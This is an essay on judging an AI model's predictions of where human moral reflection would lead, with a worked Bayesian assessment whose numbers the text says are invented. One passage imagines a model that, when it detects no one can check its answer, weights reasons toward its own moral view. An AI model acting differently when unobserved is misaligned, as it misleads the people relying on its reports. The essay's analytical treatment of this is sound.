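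In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong sees a fairly straight line from the declaration that all men are created equal to votes for women, which suggests that people can extend a moral idea a long way without losing it. He also thinks that if we threw away the idea of legal equality and rebuilt one from people's raw feelings about fairness, we might end up with something quite different. The two claims are compatible, since a moral idea's development can look direct in hindsight even if it could have gone differently.

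### Standards that change along the way

In ten years the two hundred may also change their minds about what counts as a good reason. Carlsmith points out that even the standard of consistency can be open to revision when people extend their concepts to unfamiliar cases. Armstrong similarly told AXRP that we use our values to judge whether a value has extended well to a new situation, so the values we judge with have to extend to that situation too.

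Some changes of this kind would be easy to correct for, because the model's mechanism would still be right and only one number would be wrong. The model assumes that two-thirds of the people who lose their reason for accepting the experiments change their minds. Among people who have practiced examining their own views for years, the share might be nine-tenths. Then 81 of the 90 would change their minds instead of 60, and 39 people would still accept the experiments.

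It would be worse if the group decided that nobody may use an animal that can't consent, and so stopped weighing pain against benefits. A model that had tracked everyone's weights correctly until then would be calculating something that no longer decided their answers. This is Lucas's problem again, except that the change affects F as well as θ.

### More than one way to extend a concept

Armstrong notes that the old idea of temperature has two successors. One is the quantity that physicists define in terms of energy and entropy, and the other is how hot or cold something feels. Neither is the only correct way to continue what people meant before. "Harming a pig" could divide in the same way, into causing it pain and cutting short a life that it had an interest in continuing. Painless experiments would be harmless in the first sense but not the second, and the way people now use the word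 "harm" may not settle which sense they should keep.

A model could still predict how many people would adopt each sense, unless the specification leaves even the odds undetermined. Sometimes the choice between senses matters less than it seems. Carlsmith's example is a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation. There may be no answer to whether it is alive, but it lacks much of what makes people care about living things. The pigs' case is different, because their pain is just as bad whichever sense of "harm" people adopt.

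Armstrong suggests caution where several extensions are possible. Most people want a good amount of each thing they value and care less about getting more of it, so a compromise can often satisfy several extensions fairly well, unless what is good under one extension is wrong under another. As a compromise, the city could pay for research on tissue and allow only painless experiments in the meantime.

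### What more knowledge of the model could answer

Investigators could test whether the model takes account of the order of arguments by describing the same ten years with the arguments rearranged and seeing whether the prediction changes. If it stays at 60 while groups of real people who hear the speakers in different orders end up with very different views, they have found a fault without waiting ten years. If it ranges from 40 to 90, they know that a single number was misleading and can ask for a range. Carlsmith suggests giving AIs the chance to reflect and studying what happens, and a model could reflect through a thousand simulated decades. But agreement among them would show only that the model's reflection converges, and investigators would need experiments on people to learn whether human reflection does too.

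Interventions could also show how the model treats changing standards: whether it keeps the weights people give to different considerations fixed, lets them grow, or allows for people who stop weighing altogether. That would turn a vague assumption that the mechanism still applies into a specific claim, such as that concern for animal pain grows by 10% for each year of study. A year-long experiment with several thousand people might test that claim, though it couldn't detect a change that begins in the seventh year.

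Learning more about the model helps least when reflection has no single result. Investigators might discover that the model represents several outcomes and reports the one closest to its own opinion, which would be a good reason to distrust its prediction. But if the specification leaves the outcome open, there is no further fact to find in the network or in people. The city would have to complete the specification by deciding who takes part, in what order they hear the arguments and whose standards they follow. A model might predict where each choice would lead, but officials would still have to choose, and they should publish their choice with the prediction.

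## A worked assessment with numbers

Suppose the officials have published those choices and now ask the model whether most of the two hundred adults would still accept experiments on pigs after ten years of study under the published terms. The model predicts that only 60 would, so it answers no. An assessor has to tell the city how confident to be in that answer.

Every number in her assessment is invented, including the test results. The calculation shows how different kinds of evidence combine and which inputs matter most, but it isn't evidence about any real model.

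A real assessor would have to guess some of the inputs too. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares decisions about AI with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that people who have to choose must work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on arguments that an AI system is safe, but thought that trying could improve the arguments.

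### Three hypotheses about the model

The assessor considers three accounts of how the model works and gives each a prior, the probability she assigns it before seeing any test results.

- **R** (prior 0.3): the model follows the reasons that move people, however long the reflection.
- **M** (prior 0.3): it follows those reasons in familiar cases, but beyond them it falls back on whatever people commonly approve of.
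- **S** (prior 0.4): it follows surface cues throughout.

The model could answer no under R, M or S. Under R, it would do so because the tissue removes many people's reason for accepting the experiments. Under M, it might do so because people generally like to hear that humanity will grow kinder to animals. Under S, the words "ten years of study" might be enough to prompt that answer. The assessor therefore does not count the answer as evidence for any of the three.

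After each test, she updates the three probabilities using Bayes' rule. She multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the result if that hypothesis is true, then divides each product by the sum of the three products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

### The record and the reworded items

The model was right in 180 of 200 checked cases. Under all three hypotheses, it should be right about 90% of the time in such cases, so the probability of exactly 180 correct predictions is about 0.094 under each. Multiplying the priors by 0.094 gives 0.0282 for R, 0.0282 for M and 0.0376 for S. Dividing each by their sum, 0.094, returns the priors of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The record can't distinguish the hypotheses, just as it couldn't distinguish the two toy programs. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this limit in general terms.

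Someone who trusts track records could object that surface cues wouldn't predict the checked cases so accurately. If S implied only 85% accuracy on those cases, the record would favor R and M over S by about 9 to 1. It still wouldn't favor R over M, because these differ only on unfamiliar cases.

Next, the researchers reword 40 fact sheets so that the cue and the real reason point to different answers. R and M expect the model to get 85% of these items right. S expects 40%, which is worse than guessing because the cue now often misleads. The model gets 30 right and 10 wrong. Each right answer favors R and M over S by 0.85/0.40, and each wrong answer counts against them by 0.15/0.60, so together they give

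(0.85/0.40)³⁰ × (0.15/0.60)¹⁰ ≈ 6,300

if the items are independent. The probability of S falls from 0.4 to about 1 in 9,500. R and M made the same forecast, so they stay level and now have a probability of almost exactly 0.5 each. S could have started at 0.8 without making a visible difference to this result.

### The intervention

To separate R from M, investigators swap in the features for tissue that fails while the model answers the ten-year question. Its answer changes from no to yes.

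The assessor gives this result a probability of 0.7 under R. It isn't 1 because the tools might miss some of the relevant features even if the model does follow reasons. Under M she gives it 0.2, since the tissue might also affect what people commonly approve of. The new probability of R is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.35/0.45 ≈ 0.78

and M falls to 0.22. If the answer had stayed at no, R would have fallen to 0.15/0.55, or about 0.27. She should work out both figures beforehand, because an intervention that could only have raised her confidence wouldn't be a test.

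### From the model to the two hundred

So far the assessor has learned only about the model. She gives the transfer assumption a probability of 0.5. If it holds and R is true, she expects the model to be right 85% of the time. Otherwise she treats its answer as a coin flip. Her confidence in the answer is then

P(R) × P(transfer) × 0.85 + [1 − P(R) × P(transfer)] × 0.5

With R at 0.78, the probability that R and transfer both hold is 0.39. That contributes 0.39 × 0.85, or 0.33, and the remaining 0.61 contributes 0.61 × 0.5, or 0.31. Her confidence is therefore 0.64, up from 0.59 before the intervention, when R was at 0.5. Even if she became certain of R, her confidence would rise only to 0.675.

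*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies a formula of this form to a different problem. Suppose a report gives a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, a figure that holds only if its argument is sound. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe in that case, the overall chance is just over one in a million. The possibility that the argument is unsound therefore matters far more than the report's estimate. Similarly, the 85% matters less than it seems to because it applies only if both R and the transfer assumption hold.

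If transfer depends on four conditions, its probability can be about 0.5 even when each condition is fairly likely. Suppose it requires that people's ends keep the weight the model gives them, that their standards for a good reason don't change, that the order of the arguments makes no difference, and that nothing outside the model's account influences the result. If each is 85% likely and they are independent, all four hold with a probability of 0.85⁴, or 0.52. To reach 0.9, each would have to be about 97% likely. Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in a small part of a safety argument, where 95% confidence in that part required 99.3% confidence in each of its seven components.

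The table gives the confidence for different probabilities of transfer.

| Probability that transfer holds | Before the intervention (R at 0.5) | After it (R at 0.78) | If R were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.544 | 0.568 | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 0.588 | 0.636 | 0.675 |
| 0.75 | 0.631 | 0.704 | 0.763 |
| 0.9 | 0.658 | 0.745 | 0.815 |

Those who want to know the mechanism can point out that the intervention adds more confidence when transfer is likely, about 5 points at a probability of 0.5 and about 9 at 0.9. But once the assessor has done it, learning everything else about the model would add only another 4 points at 0.5. Evidence about people that raised the probability of transfer from 0.5 to 0.9 would add 11. A city with money for one more study should probably spend it on studying people, provided an affordable study could produce evidence that strong.

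Whether 0.64 is enough depends on what the city would do with the answer. Suppose it would refuse to fund the laboratory, and it thinks refusing wrongly is twice as bad as funding wrongly. Then it should refuse only if its confidence in the answer is above two-thirds, which means funding the laboratory at 0.64 and refusing at 0.745. If nothing else changes, the decision switches from funding to refusing when transfer reaches about 0.61.

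### Changing the other inputs

The assessor should also find out how much her other guesses matter. This table changes one at a time and keeps transfer at 0.5.

| Change | R after the intervention | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Priors of 0.1 for R and 0.5 for M | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Priors of 0.5 for R and 0.1 for M | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| M gives the intervention result 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
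| M gives it 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| The model is right 70% of the time, not 85%, if R and transfer hold | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| It is right 40% of the time, not 50%, if either fails | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| It is right 60% of the time if either fails | 0.78 | 0.70 |

The priors for R and M matter because we can't distinguish the two hypotheses using either the track record or the reworded items. The case for preferring R therefore depends entirely on the priors and one intervention.

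The last two rows concern a model that answers no for a reason unrelated to the two hundred. It could still be right if majorities tend to turn against such experiments, but if they usually hold firm, it will be wrong more than half the time. Changing the guess at its chance of being right from 40% to 60% raises the confidence by 12 points, more than the intervention and certainty about R do together. An assessor who has no idea how often long study overturns a majority can defend 50%, but she should say that it is a guess.

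The formula also assumes that R and transfer are independent, and they might not be. For example, if people's reasons follow stable patterns over the years, those patterns would be easier for a model to learn. The probability that both hold is at most 0.5, the smaller of the two probabilities, and at least 0.28, which is 1 minus both doubts, 0.22 and 0.5. Her confidence therefore lies between 0.60 and 0.675, however R and transfer are related.

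She shouldn't use these tables to pick new inputs that give an answer she likes better. *The Importance of Prior Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Statistics* explains that researchers try other priors to see how robust the original result is, not to replace the original priors. *Multibridge*, which describes software for such calculations, recommends registering both the main priors and the alternatives before seeing the data.

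### When forty items count as fewer

The 6,300 to 1 figure depends on the 40 items being independent. They may be related, as the questions from the same weekend in the track record were. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that on one reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for the relation between those questions tripled the margin of error. If the answers within each group of related items always agree, each group counts as a single observation.

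Suppose the researchers made the 40 items by rewording eight fact sheets five times each. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 40 items carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The ratio of 6,300 to 1 shrinks to roughly its cube root, 18 to 1, and S still has a probability of about 0.03. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using the design effect this way is a rough approximation.

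Much higher correlations occur in practice. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, derives about 45 questions from each of its rules. Questions from the same rule have a correlation of about 0.9, so the test's thousands of questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones. If the assessor's 40 items were all rewordings of a single fact sheet and had the same correlation, they would carry little more information than one item. The ratio would be about 1.3 to 1, and S would still have a probability of 0.34.

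Her final confidence would fall only from 0.64 to 0.61, assuming the intervention result has the same probability, 0.2, under S as under M. Doubt about transfer already limits her confidence, so even a large mistake about the model changes it little. With transfer at 0.9, the same mistake would lower her confidence from 0.745 to 0.70.

Asking the same question again creates the same problem. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, put 225 short scenarios to each model 30 times. Treating the 6,750 answers as independent would have made the margin of error about five and a half times too small. The assessor could make a worse mistake by repeating her intervention five times and counting each success as new evidence. Each success would multiply the odds in favor of R by 3.5, so five would multiply them by about 525. But if the model changes its answer because common approval depends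 on the tissue, it will do so every time. She would learn more from a different intervention, such as suppressing the features for popular opinion.

### A hypothesis nobody listed

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses, so one of them can come out far ahead even if they are all false. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gives an example in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his probability textbook. A researcher compares extrasensory perception with only one alternative, and the data give extrasensory perception a probability that begins with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point. Other people reasonably remain unconvinced, because the calculation leaves out every other explanation, such as trickery.

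The assessor's three hypotheses leave out a model that follows people's reasons but, when it detects that nobody can check the answer, gives more weight to the reasons that favor its own moral view. Such a model would do as well as R on the record, the reworded items and the intervention. Suppose she gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.1 and reduces the other three in proportion, to 0.27, 0.27 and 0.36. After all the tests, R has a probability of 0.60, M has 0.17 and the new hypothesis has 0.22. If a model of this kind is right half the time, her confidence falls from 0.64 to 0.61. With a prior of 0.3 for the new hypothesis, her confidence falls to 0.56.

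R is still 3.5 times as probable as M. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) argues that discovering a new possibility shouldn't change the relative probability of old ones that it doesn't contradict. The assessor can therefore keep her comparison of R and M while admitting that both are less likely than she thought.

Her results may already hint that a hypothesis is missing. Under either R or M, the model should get about 34 of the reworded items right, and it got 30. If either hypothesis is true, the probability of a score of 30 or lower is about 7%, which is unusual but not alarming. The score is about 3.9 times as likely under a hypothesis of 75% accuracy as under R or M.

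But she would have chosen the 75% after seeing the score, and she could fit any score perfectly this way. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the usual Bayesian method covers how to update a hypothesis but not what probability to give one created to fit the data. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) adds that adjusting a theory to known evidence can make it seem to have predicted that evidence better than it did. If she takes the 75% hypothesis seriously, she should test it on 40 new items.

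### A question without an answer

All of this assumes that the two hundred would reach a definite result. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith lists indeterminacy as a problem for the view that what people should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value. Even with the published terms, enough about the ten years may remain open that neither yes nor no is correct.

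Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the question has no answer, and that her 0.64 applies only if it has one. The model is then right with probability 0.8 × 0.64, or 0.51, wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.36, or 0.29, and neither with probability 0.20. She should report all three numbers. If she reported only 0.51, the city might think the model's prediction was worthless, although the model is still nearly twice as likely to be right as wrong. If she reported only 0.64, the city wouldn't know that it may have to settle part of the question itself.

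The assessment changes if the result varies from run to run but has definite odds. For example, the ten years might turn the majority against the experiments in 70% of possible runs and leave it in favor in the rest. A yes-or-no prediction could then be right at most 70% of the time. Using 0.70 in place of 0.85 lowers the assessor's confidence from 0.64 to 0.58, and she would do better to ask the model for the odds instead of a yes or a no.

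### What an assessor should report

Calculations like this one are easy to publish without the parts readers need to question them. Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, cites a review of 99 applied studies, about 88% of which didn't test how much their priors affected the results. He recommends justifying the priors, showing the results for a range of them, and stating how high a prior would have to be to change the decision. In the example, with the prior for S still at 0.4 and transfer at 0.5, the city would refuse the laboratory only if the prior for R were at least 0.51.

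An assessor of a deep prediction should report:

- the exact question, the terms of the reflection, and the probability that it has no definite answer;
- every hypothesis about the model, with its prior, the reason for that prior and the date she fixed it;
- what each hypothesis expected from each test and what happened, including tests that couldn't tell the hypotheses apart;
- how many independent groups the test items came from, as well as how many items there were;
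- the probability that the transfer assumption holds, with the evidence about people that supports it;
- how often she expects the model to be right if its mechanism or the transfer assumption fails;
- the final confidence over a range of inputs, and the highest figure that certainty about the mechanism could give;
- the confidence the city needs before it acts, and which inputs would have to change for it to decide differently.
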